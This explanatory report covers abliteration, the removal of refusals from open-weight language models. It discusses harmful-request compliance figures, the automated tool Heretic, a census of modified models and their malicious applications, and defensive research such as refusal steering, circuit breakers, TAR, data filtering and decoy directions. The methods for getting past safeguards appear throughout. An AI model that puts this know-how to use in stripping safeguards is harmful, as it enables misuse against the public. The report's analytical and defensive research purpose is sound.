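| Words of doubt, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both modified models were more optimistic than the originals. The rising market can't explain the gap, since both versions were tested on the same market and the gap also appeared in weeks when it fell. The optimism didn't help, as none of the models showed any skill at picking shares. Confidence fell very slightly in the modified Gemma and rose in the other modified model, which counts against the idea that removing refusals simply makes a model bolder.

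Fafuła predicted the rise in optimism before collecting the data, which makes it the most trustworthy of these results. Another prediction, about very low confidence, failed. The finding about words of doubt is more tentative because Fafuła finalized the word list only after collecting the data. All the results come from one task in Polish, using models from a single uploader who hasn't fully disclosed the method. The study would be worth repeating with another uploader's models and a subject other than finance.

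The modified Gemma in Fafuła's experiment also had a more mundane problem, an outdated settings file that garbled instructions before they reached the model. Fafuła noticed, discarded the results and reran that part, but someone using the model at home would probably just find it a bit worse and not know why.

The fall on TruthfulQA and the rise in optimism may be related, since the modified model is readier to go along with both popular myths and the hope that a share will rise. Fafuła raises the possibility that the optimism is part of a more general agreeableness, but nobody has tested this. Such agreeableness would matter more to someone who wants an honest opinion on a business plan than to someone writing a story.

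The 2024 claim therefore holds up for general knowledge, but less well for reasoning and judgement. None of the losses makes modified models useless, and for most purposes a user would accept them in exchange for fewer refusals.

### What people want them for

The most familiar complaint is about needless refusals, and the study of criminal courts shows how these can cause practical problems. Courts need to translate and summarise accounts of crimes, and a model trained to avoid unpleasant subjects may leave things out. Graders found that the original model had sanitised 12.3 percent of its summaries, compared with 3.7 percent after modification. Translation quality barely changed.

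The modified model no longer refused any of the harmless requests in a standard test, but the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 14.5 to 55.5 percent. A publicly available modified version of the same model answered 82.5 percent of the harmful requests. A court clerk who downloads that version to get an accurate summary also gets a model that will help with most harmful requests.

Security work is another common reason. People who test computer systems for weaknesses need to write the kind of code attackers use, and ordinary models often refuse to help. Young also mentions researchers who study bias or simulate human behaviour, including harmful behaviour. These uses are legitimate, but anyone can claim them, and a request for attack code looks much the same whoever sends it.

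Fiction and sexual role-play come up repeatedly in accounts of how people use modified models. Hartford had mentioned both in 2023, and Sokhansanj used "roleplay" as a search term to find modified models. Lin and colleagues found websites built on uncensored models that offered erotic role-play and storytelling, as well as help with hacking. 10a Labs found that general chat was the most common purpose of software projects that use modified models, followed by security tools and document processing, with sexual role-play and stories well behind. These projects show what people build with the models, which may differ from what they do with them in private.

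A model run on one's own computer doesn't send conversations to a company, whether or not it has been modified, so privacy is a weaker reason to choose a modified copy than it may seem. But Sokhansanj points out that downloads of modified copies can be harder to trace, because some developers make people log in before downloading a model, while third parties who upload copies often don't. This appeals both to people who dislike being tracked and to people with something to hide.

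None of these works surveyed the people who download modified models. The reasons given for using them come from people who make them, write about them or build products with them, and anyone with criminal plans is unlikely to say so. Sokhansanj's test gives a small clue to the makers' priorities, because compliance rose least for requests involving prejudice, such as an argument that women are unsuited to leadership. Sokhansanj suggests that makers put little effort into that kind of output.

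If people use modified models mainly because refusals irritate them, developers could reduce demand by refusing less often or by letting users adjust what a model will discuss. Sokhansanj recommends something similar, so that people who want a model closer to their own values don't have to turn to one with no limits. This would probably satisfy novelists and court clerks, but it wouldn't reduce demand from users who want answers that developers have good reason to withhold.

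## Defensive research that followed, 2024 to 2026

Arditi and colleagues expected their 2024 finding to encourage research into sturdier safeguards, and researchers have since proposed many. Some rely on the refusal direction, while others respond to the fine-tuning studies of 2023 and would probably have appeared without the 2024 finding. Some of the earliest constructive uses of the direction were unrelated to tampering. One addressed the complaint that ordinary models refuse too much, which is a common reason for choosing a modified model.

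### Fewer needless refusals, and refusals by rule

Chat models sometimes refuse a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, such as "kill" in "how do I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to stop a program. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues looked for a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies these needless refusals, so that they could suppress the pattern.

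The researchers' first attempt removed too many refusals. The 7-billion-weight Llama 2 answered every harmless question in one test, but it also answered 46.1 percent of harmful requests, up from 2.3 percent. The pattern behind needless refusals overlapped heavily with the one behind proper refusals, so the researchers next suppressed only the part of the first pattern that the second didn't share. The model then answered 3.1 percent of the harmful requests, while the share of harmless questions it answered rose from 14.8 to 65.6 percent.

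Four other models improved by 13 to 26 points on the same harmless questions. Their MMLU scores moved by less than one point, and their compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose by two points at most. A developer can also adjust the strength of the change, which helps with borderline questions such as how to cut the head off a fish.

Wang and colleagues used the technique from the 2024 publication and its collections of harmful and harmless requests. A developer could apply their method before releasing a model.

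*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for adding refusals rather than removing them. Strengthening a refusal pattern normally makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so the method uses a second pattern to detect the subject of a request and strengthens refusal only for chosen subjects. An operator can write rules such as "refuse hate speech and adult content" or "refuse everything except legal questions."

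They tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. It raised a Qwen model's refusal rate from 45.8 to 90.7 percent for harmful requests and from zero to 2.2 percent for harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 19.3 to 83.3 percent. Restricting a model to a single subject worked better when that subject differed more from the others in the test, as hate speech did compared with legal opinions. An operator can also use the method to turn refusals off for chosen subjects.

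Lee and colleagues cite the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues, but they found their refusal pattern by combining methods from earlier research on steering models, so they would probably have done this work without it. Sheng, Shen and colleagues drew more on the 2024 paper in *AlphaSteer* (2025), which credits it with the idea of inducing refusals by strengthening the refusal direction.

Both methods act while a model is running. They suit a company that hosts a chatbot, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the extra software.

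### Training a model to refuse without the direction

In September 2024, five months after the forum post, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues at Meta and two universities turned the finding into a training method, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. They first examined four ways of tricking a model through the wording of a request, ranging from strings of near-gibberish to templates written by people. All four weakened the refusal direction, and the tricks mostly stopped working when the researchers restored it to its usual strength. Arditi and colleagues had already seen this with the gibberish strings, but Yu and colleagues showed that it also applied to very different tricks.

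Adversarial training means exposing a model to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them. It usually takes a lot of computation, because it requires repeated searches for successful attacks as the model changes. Yu and colleagues avoided these searches by suppressing the refusal direction in some of the training examples and training the model to refuse anyway, so that it had to learn other signs that a request was harmful. By their count, this took about 1/1,700 as much computation as one earlier method and a tenth as much as two others.

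The table shows the share of 400 harmful requests that got a harmful answer when the researchers suppressed the refusal direction, averaged over three AI judges.

| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | After the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

More ordinary training barely helped Llama 3, so the improvement came from the new method and not just from extra examples of refusals. The trained models also resisted most of the wording tricks better than the originals, and their MMLU scores changed by less than one point. These gains could help closed models too, since people try the same tricks on them.

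The tampering test was fairly easy, however, because it used the same kind of interference that the models had been trained against. Yu and colleagues also reported failures when a request made the model use a style of language very different from its training examples, and they warned that better test results could make people overconfident. Their method, in this form, depended on the 2024 finding.

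### More than one direction

Other researchers tested whether refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found groups of related directions, which they call cones, and showed that directions drawn from anywhere in a cone can control refusal. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

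This means that the single direction described in 2024 was a simplification, although suppressing it still prevents most refusals. It might also help explain the few refusals that remained in the original experiments, which a reader of the forum post had asked about.

Researchers disagree about what the extra directions do. Wollschläger and colleagues treat some of them as separate mechanisms. *INSEP*, a 2026 JPMorgan paper by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues on a new defence, cites contrary evidence from a 2026 study by Joad and colleagues. That study found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect. If that is right, the directions affect how a model words its refusal more than whether it refuses.

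A second complication is that recognising harm and refusing may be separate steps. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models represent the two separately, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends this to newer models that reason before they answer. In OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the pattern for harmfulness clearly separated harmful from harmless requests, but its overlap with the pattern for refusal was only 0.16, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

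The results were less consistent across four models. The researchers showed that the harm pattern influences refusals in OLMo, but found only a correlation in gpt-oss. A third model seemed to base its refusals on moral content in general, and the fourth could have been using either that or the harm pattern.

Arditi and colleagues had acknowledged that their "refusal direction" might represent harm, and this research tries to settle whether it does. It is also useful for defence, because if a modified model still represents a request as harmful and has lost only the link between that representation and refusal, a developer may be able to build several such links instead of one.

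### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are alike. A typical refusal is a short apology, which might produce a compact signal inside the model. They trained models to give longer refusals that provide a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then explain why. They hoped this would spread the signal out so that nobody could remove it without damaging the rest of the model.

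The training set paired 4,289 harmful requests with long refusals written by GPT-4o. It also included 5,711 ordinary questions with answers, to keep the models useful. The researchers then abliterated both the original and the retrained models and asked them 550 harmful questions. The table shows the share of questions refused, as judged by another AI model.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, abliterated | Retrained | Retrained, abliterated |
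|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The retraining lowered MMLU scores by about one point. Abliteration then damaged the retrained models more than the ordinary ones, as the researchers had hoped. The retrained Llama 2 lost another 4.6 points, and only 89.1 percent of its answers were still coherent.

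That damage also makes the refusal figures harder to trust. The judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, and a garbled answer would usually count as safe, so some of the 92.7 percent may be garbled text. All three models were small, and the researchers didn't compare their defence with any other or test it against fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues had addressed abliteration eight months earlier, though the researchers believed nobody had. Ordinary users might also tire of reading an overview of phishing before learning that the model won't help with it.

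This defence was a direct reply to the 2024 paper. It had no other purpose than to counter the method described there.

### Circuit breakers and tamper-resistant training

Two better-known defences have different origins. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt harmful answers as the model produces them. They trained the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activity, while its activity on harmless material stays the same. A model tricked into starting a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it sensibly.

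Their paper came out in June 2024, the same month as the full paper on the refusal direction. It grew out of Zou's 2023 research on reading and controlling models' internal activity, and would almost certainly have appeared without the refusal-direction work.

Circuit breakers were mainly a defence against tricks in the wording of requests, and they did poorly when other researchers altered the weights. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several protected models and then tried to get harmful answers from them. They succeeded 84.8 percent of the time with the circuit-breaker model and 72.5 percent of the time with the ordinary Llama 3 8B.

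Tamirisa and colleagues designed their own defence, TAR, to survive fine-tuning. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning, measured how the model behaved afterwards, and adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. They were responding to the fine-tuning studies of 2023 and don't cite Arditi and colleagues, so this line of work did not stem from the 2024 publication.

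The researchers used TAR for two purposes. One was to suppress knowledge related to weapons, which they measured with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing it. Guessing would score 25 percent. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The last column of the table shows how much the protection reduced general knowledge before any attack.

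| Subject | No defence | Best alternative, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR was the first method to keep scores close to random guessing. But it also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a loss few developers would accept in a model that competes for users.

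TAR was also meant to protect refusals, but it helped much less with this. In the paper's own tests, harmful requests still succeeded 63.9 percent of the time after five fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5 percent without TAR. (The 63.9 percent figure comes from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7 percent.) With TAR, the model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their experiments in *Deep Ignorance* because the method was delicate and took a lot of computation. They cited earlier work in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Later tests, including those in Kuo, Smith and Yadav's *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), showed that many defences of this kind were weak.

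### Leaving the knowledge out

All the defences that protect refusals are limited because the model keeps whatever dangerous knowledge it picked up from its original training text. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Removing the wrapper makes those abilities available again at once.

A developer can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning has tended to hide this knowledge without removing it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

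O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried keeping harmful knowledge out of a model from the start, rather than training the model to refuse. Removing refusals can't expose knowledge the model never learned, so an attacker must teach it the subject, which takes suitable texts, computing power and enough expertise to choose the texts.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Software searched each document for terms associated with biological threats, and more than 90 percent of documents contained too few to need a closer look. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the rest, while in the milder version a small AI model reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than one percent to the computing needed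 for training.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. They first removed many questions that a model could answer by guesswork, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original set. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions and about as well on everything else.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant scientific text. The models remained resistant to this training, and by this measure filtering was more than ten times as durable as the earlier defences. Harmless fine-tuning, which people routinely do to adapt open-weight models for ordinary work, also made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers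 in a model trained on unfiltered text.

Each of these attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs, and an organised group could easily use more computing power. The models were also small and unfinished by commercial standards, and the team didn't train them to hold a conversation. The experiment shows that filtering can make tampering much more laborious, but it didn't test a large modern model against a well-funded attacker.

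Filtering also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard to answer alone but easy with the right scientific abstract. With the abstract included, the filtered models did well. Circuit breakers made models worse at using the supplied text, and combining them with filtering worked better than either defence alone. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the text.

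O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model may add little, because a person who can find the right text could read it themselves. That is fair for a simple fact, but a capable model can also explain a difficult paper or work out why an experiment failed. Their argument therefore becomes weaker as models get better at using what a user gives them.

Skills are harder than facts to filter out of training data. A model that can write a persuasive business email can also write a persuasive phishing email, and the knowledge a programmer needs to fix a security flaw is much the same as the knowledge needed to exploit it. The same documents teach both uses, so a developer who removed the harmful skill would remove the useful one as well. Filtering therefore suits a narrow subject such as dangerous biology much better than fraud, harassment or hacking. It also can't change models that people have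 already downloaded.

The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores.

This research addresses the problem of fine-tuning, which the 2023 papers had already shown, and did not depend on the refusal direction. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) continues this line of work and addresses a remaining problem, that a released model may later learn a forbidden ability from new, harmless-looking data.

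### The defences of 2026

In the second half of 2026, researchers published several defences aimed specifically at abliteration, most of which try to mislead the person doing it. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) disguises the refusal signal by replacing it with random substitutes that the rest of the model can still use. After abliteration, a protected Llama 3 8B refused only 2.16 points more often than an unprotected copy. Gemma 2 9B refused 14.70 points more often but lost more of its general ability, and the rate of harmful output hardly changed, so it isn't clear that the extra refusals prevented harmful output.

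*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that adds a strong false signal to a model, so that someone trying to remove refusals removes the decoy instead. The method takes about two minutes on one GPU and needs no retraining, which would make it practical for a developer that releases models often. It cut the success rate of standard abliteration on Llama 3 8B from 85 to 1.8 percent, and kept the rate below 10 percent in six model families. Against an attacker who knew about the decoy and adapted to it, the success rate rose to 65 percent in the worst case, compared with 58 percent for the best older defence.

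Muhamed and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't fine-tune the model and doesn't have a copy from before the decoy was added. Both assumptions often fail in practice. A model hub, for example, could not use the decoy to protect a model that people have already downloaded. *Fool's Gold* (2026) is another defence based on deception.

Abliteration depends on the difference between a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. In *INSEP*, Brugere and colleagues trained models so that their activity on both kinds of request looks alike along the refusal direction. They also trained the models to keep refusing, so refusal had to depend on something other than that difference.

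Brugere and colleagues' comparison with other defences may be more valuable than their own defence. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) had described a crisis in the field in *TamperBench*, because every group chose its own attacks and measures and nobody could compare the results. They built a shared set of tests in response. Brugere and colleagues found the same problem when they reviewed earlier defences against abliteration. None of the original papers had tested more than one form of abliteration or used more than five models.

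Researchers tested seven defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights, against four forms of abliteration and one method that leaves the weights unchanged. They scored models from 0 to 1, giving credit for avoiding harmful answers only if the model also stayed coherent, answered harmless questions and kept its general knowledge.

| Defence | Average score | Lowest score on any model |
|---|---|---|
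| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.629 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.326 |
| ART, which trains against abliteration | 0.556 | 0.370 |
| Training under disturbed internal activity | 0.517 | 0.087 |
| Booster, built to resist fine-tuning | 0.474 | 0.039 |
| No defence | 0.469 | 0.251 |
| Training with the refusal direction suppressed | 0.391 | 0.292 |
| Random substitutes for the refusal signal | 0.378 | 0.083 |

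Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least two of the eight models. The method of Yu and colleagues, which had looked strong in 2024, did worse on five. Some defences appeared safe only because they had broken the model. One protected model gave almost no harmful answers, but it also refused 86 percent of harmless requests. Another, asked about making a prank document, produced a heading and some repetitive nonsense. Earlier studies that measured only harm would have counted both as successes.

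Brugere and colleagues designed the score on which their own defence won, so the result warrants some caution. They ran the rival methods on default settings, although they also tuned several of them on one model, and the best of these still fell short. The requests they used to attack the models came largely from the same collections they had used to train INSEP. They didn't test INSEP against an attacker who adapts to it, which is the kind that did the most damage to the decoy defence.

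INSEP doesn't protect against fine-tuning either. In a small test on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the undefended version had a harm score of 0.727 after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and the seven defended versions scored between 0.705 and 0.790. Brugere and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a separate problem, although it is another easy way to remove a model's refusals.

### What the defensive work owed to the disclosure

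The 2024 publication clearly led to a lot of research, but most of the defences that depend on it exist to counter the method it made popular. Defences against abliteration are a benefit of publishing only if someone would otherwise have discovered the method and used it while nobody was prepared. If not, they repair part of a problem that the publication helped create.

The work on needless refusals is better evidence of a benefit, because it would be useful even if nobody had ever altered a model's weights. Yu and colleagues' discovery that several ways of tricking a model act on the same internal pattern is also better evidence, though their training method has performed poorly since.

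Publication probably brought these constructive uses forward by months rather than years, because several groups were close to the finding. Wang and colleagues credit Zou's group with extracting a refusal pattern in 2023, using the same basic technique as Arditi and colleagues. Lee and colleagues obtained one by another route.

Arditi and colleagues could also have disclosed their method only to the main developers. That might have been enough for Yu, who did the work as an intern at Meta, but it would have excluded Truong, who works independently, and perhaps the university group behind the longer refusals. Open publication led more people to work on defences, but their results so far are modest, and the most durable defence, filtering, came from research that didn't depend on the disclosure.

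Developers also show little sign of having adopted these defenses. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that some leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models don't mention any tests of tampering. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to tampering to create a real barrier to misuse.

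## Automated removal and mass copying from November 2025

Between January 2024 and October 2025, people published about three new modified models a day on Hugging Face. Making one required some understanding of how language models work internally, or at least the skill to adapt someone else's code. In late 2025, a German software developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, released Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. By November, people were using it to make more than half of new modified models, according to the AI security company 10a Labs.

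### Heretic and its author's reasons

In May 2026, the Financial Times used Heretic to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The Irish Times also published the report, as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that this might once have taken "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person.

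Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, went further in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, broadcast the same month, saying that removing refusals had once been a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory. That overstates the earlier difficulty, because Arditi and colleagues had published demonstration code in 2024 and roughly 640 accounts had published modified models before Heretic existed. Heretic made the biggest difference to people who could install a program but couldn't have repaired that code when it failed on a new model.

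Automated removal also saved time. Weidmann told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Hartford began training his version of Mixtral the day after Mistral released it in December 2023, which was quick at the time.

Weidmann, who died in November 2026, defended the project in public several times. He told NPR that an AI model is a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". The search engine comparison fits a model that repeats what a library already contains, but it fits less well when the model writes working code for the person asking.

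He also objected to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable, which he thought created a "stifling intellectual climate". Hartford had made almost the same complaint in 2023. Weidmann added a newer argument, that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

This argument has some merit. A government or a large company can hire people to retrain an open-weight model, so refusals mostly restrain those who can't. But the most capable models are closed, and Heretic can't alter them, so the powerful keep that advantage whatever happens to Llama or Gemma. The argument also applies equally to every refusal. Someone might accept it for political opinions and reject it for nerve agents, but they can't use abliteration to remove only the political refusals.

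Free Press Journal's *German AI Researcher Found Dead In Locked Room At Bhopal Home* quotes Weidmann's last post about these questions, from 28 November 2026. He feared that people might come to see everything through AI, and called independently helping to shape that view "nothing less than the fight for humanity in you". This is a good reason to want control over one's own model, but it applies less well to the many people who download a model that a stranger has altered, since they have replaced a company's choices with the stranger's. Fafuła's experiment with share prices suggests that they may also get unintended changes in the model's judgement.

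### How 10a Labs counted the models

10a Labs published the fullest count of modified models in September 2026. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed every upload by 15 known makers of modified models, which produced 17,727 candidates. It then used GPT-5 to sort them and reject nearly a third as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026.

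| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 |
| Blends of a modified model with other models | 547 |
| Datasets classed as malicious | 178 |

An "original" here is a repository whose owner removed the refusals.

GPT-5 sorted the candidates once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown. GPT-5 had graded models' answers accurately in Sokhansanj's study, but here it had to decide from an upload's description whether the owner had removed the refusals or only converted the file, which is a different task. The census also leaves out private repositories and other hubs, such as China's ModelScope.

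Still, the totals fit the earlier evidence. Sokhansanj's data suggested that distinct modified models numbered in the low thousands in September 2025, and the monthly rates in the census imply about 1,960 originals by the end of October.

The share of new repositories derived from Chinese models rose from 1 percent at the beginning of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. Four-fifths of these repositories are based on Alibaba's Qwen family. Small models remain the most common, and 41 percent of all entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights.

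### Many makers, few copiers

At least 1,055 accounts published originals. Of these, 61 percent published only one, while 22 accounts published 31 percent of the originals. At least 1,011 accounts published repackaged copies, but only 24 percent of the accounts that published originals also published copies.

Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52 percent of all the copies. The largest alone made 2,905, or 36 percent. It takes public requests, has handled around 3,000 discussions with users, and automates part of the work. The third-largest account identifies itself with the same team, so one operation seems to be behind about 40 percent of the copies.

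These copiers convert models of every kind for people with modest hardware, and are not necessarily campaigning for uncensored AI. The third-largest account has converted more than 26,000 models, including 364 copies of modified ones. Another large copier, with 218 copies of modified models, is a community of about 4,000 members who convert models for Apple computers.

### Why copies survive a deletion

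A repackaged copy is a complete model stored in another account, often in another format and sometimes on another site. If the maker or Hugging Face deletes the original, the copy still works, and so do any files people have already downloaded.

10a Labs calculates that each original has 2.4 copies on average and concludes that removing originals does little to reduce supply. But the copies are unevenly distributed. One maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the remaining originals average fewer than two each, and some probably have none. A popular model will almost certainly remain available after its maker deletes it, but an obscure one could well disappear.

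The second-largest copier had published 936 copies, 11 percent of the total, and chose models by looking for words associated with uncensoring. After 10a Labs collected its data, the account's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why.

The census is inconsistent about what happened to the 936 copies. Its table of copiers lists them as removed, but its discussion describes them as persisting elsewhere. Both can be true if the account's own files are gone but the same models survive as originals, as other people's copies and on users' own disks. That is very likely the case for many of them, but 10a Labs doesn't report how many of the 936 it could still find, so this remains a reasonable inference.

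The deleted account made copies rather than original models. Its deletion removed roughly one in nine of the recorded copies at once, a bigger loss than removing any single maker's originals could have caused. This is why 10a Labs calls copying the narrowest point in the supply. The loss could matter to someone with a laptop, because the full-size original may not fit on it. But the originals remained available for another volunteer to convert, and the largest copier already takes requests. Deleting a few large accounts would probably cause a temporary shortage of convenient copies, and its length would depend on how soon somebody replaced the accounts.

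### How much of the increase Heretic explains

The number of new originals rose sharply after Heretic appeared. 10a Labs gives the monthly rates before and after, and the rest of the comparison is calculated from those rates.

| | Before Heretic | After Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 22 months | 4.5 months |
| New originals per month | about 89 | about 338 |
| New originals in the period | about 1,960 | about 1,520 |
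| Expected at the earlier rate | – | about 400 |
| Excess | – | about 1,120 |

Heretic accounts for only part of the excess. People used the program to make 55.5 percent of new originals in November 2025 and 54 percent in the first months of 2026. At 54 percent, they used it for about 820 of the 1,520 models and made the other 700 in other ways. Those 700 alone are 300 more than the old rate would have produced by all methods combined, so something else also increased output, even if none of the 820 would have existed without Heretic.

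New open-weight models are one likely cause, as Sokhansanj had already noticed that uploads of modified versions tend to jump after important releases. Another likely cause is growing interest in running AI at home, but the census doesn't separate their effects.

Some of the 820 may also have replaced models that people would have made with older tools. The best evidence on this is from November, when Heretic users published 132 originals and everybody else published about 106, slightly above the long-run average of 89. Output by the older methods should have fallen if existing makers had simply switched to Heretic. It didn't, which suggests that Heretic mostly added to the supply at first. However, this is only one month of data, and growth from other causes could have hidden a switch.

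The expected figure of 400 is probably too low as well. The average of 89 a month includes early 2024, before hobbyists had taken up abliteration, so the rate just before Heretic may have been higher. With November's 106 as the baseline instead, the expected number is about 480 and the excess about 1,040. The census includes only repositories that were still online when the company searched. More of the older ones will have been deleted by then, which would make the earlier rate look lower than it was.

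Heretic's real share could also be higher than 54 percent, because some makers may have used it without saying so. About 21 percent of all the originals carry no sign of how their makers removed the refusals, and another 17 percent are labelled as abliterated but don't name a tool.

Heretic can account for at most about 73 percent of the excess, based on the available labels. It probably accounts for most of the excess, but a confident estimate would require knowing what its users would have done without it.

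10a Labs also credits Heretic with raising the number of makers from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, but the company's other figures make this doubtful. Heretic users published an average of 4.6 models each, so 820 models would mean only about 180 users, some of whom had surely published modified models before. More than half of the roughly 415 new makers must then have used something else, unless many of the unlabelled models were also made with Heretic.

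Heretic's users seem unusually persistent. Just under half of them published only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning. One account used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. A fairly small number of enthusiasts can therefore produce a thousand extra models.

How much this matters depends on which models they chose. Someone looking for a chatbot that won't refuse gains almost nothing from a tenth modified version of the same Llama. They gain more if someone removes a new model's refusals on the day it comes out, or modifies a less popular model that nobody had modified before. The census doesn't show how many of the extra models were the first modified version of the original, and it can't show how many people ran Heretic without uploading the result.

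### Applications built on modified models

10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, to find out what people do with the models. It kept 1,643 applications, out of 44,705 candidates, that use, recommend or default to a modified model.

The company classed 411 of the applications, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious. These include applications designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, but also those offering "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", a description that could cover many things. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It classed none as harmless, although 16 percent of the applications process documents. The 25 percent is best read as the share that advertise a harmful purpose.

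At least 145 of the 411 malicious applications must be something other than hacking tools, such as chatbots that promise to help with anything. Only nine are dedicated malware generators, and 145 would be left after subtracting those nine and all 257 cybersecurity tools, even if every cybersecurity tool were malicious.

The number of applications is also a poor measure of how many people use them. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. More than a third of those stars belong to 109 applications built on one maker's models. The role-play and storytelling projects average fewer than four. Many of the 1,643 are probably personal experiments that hardly anyone else has run. Exceptions include 110 projects that mention the messaging service Telegram, where a single operator can offer a modified model to people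 who have never installed one.

Of the applications, 499 (30 percent) use models from the Dolphin family, which Hartford began in 2023. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to convenience, because Ollama includes Dolphin in its library and a programmer can add it to a project with very little effort. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43 percent of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14 percent. Programmers evidently choose a model that is easy to install over the newest or most thoroughly altered one.

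For example, one developer's two hacking tools, which have 226 stars between them, both run on a Dolphin version of Mixtral. Hartford started the Dolphin line months before anyone published the refusal direction. The developer built the tools by adding written instructions, an interface and connections to other software, and didn't need to alter the model any further.

People were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, several months before Heretic, so Heretic can't have started it. 10a Labs links the growth to improvements in Ollama's library at about the same time. That is plausible, but a comparison with applications built on ordinary models would make it more convincing. If those multiplied just as fast, the cause may simply be that more people were writing AI software.

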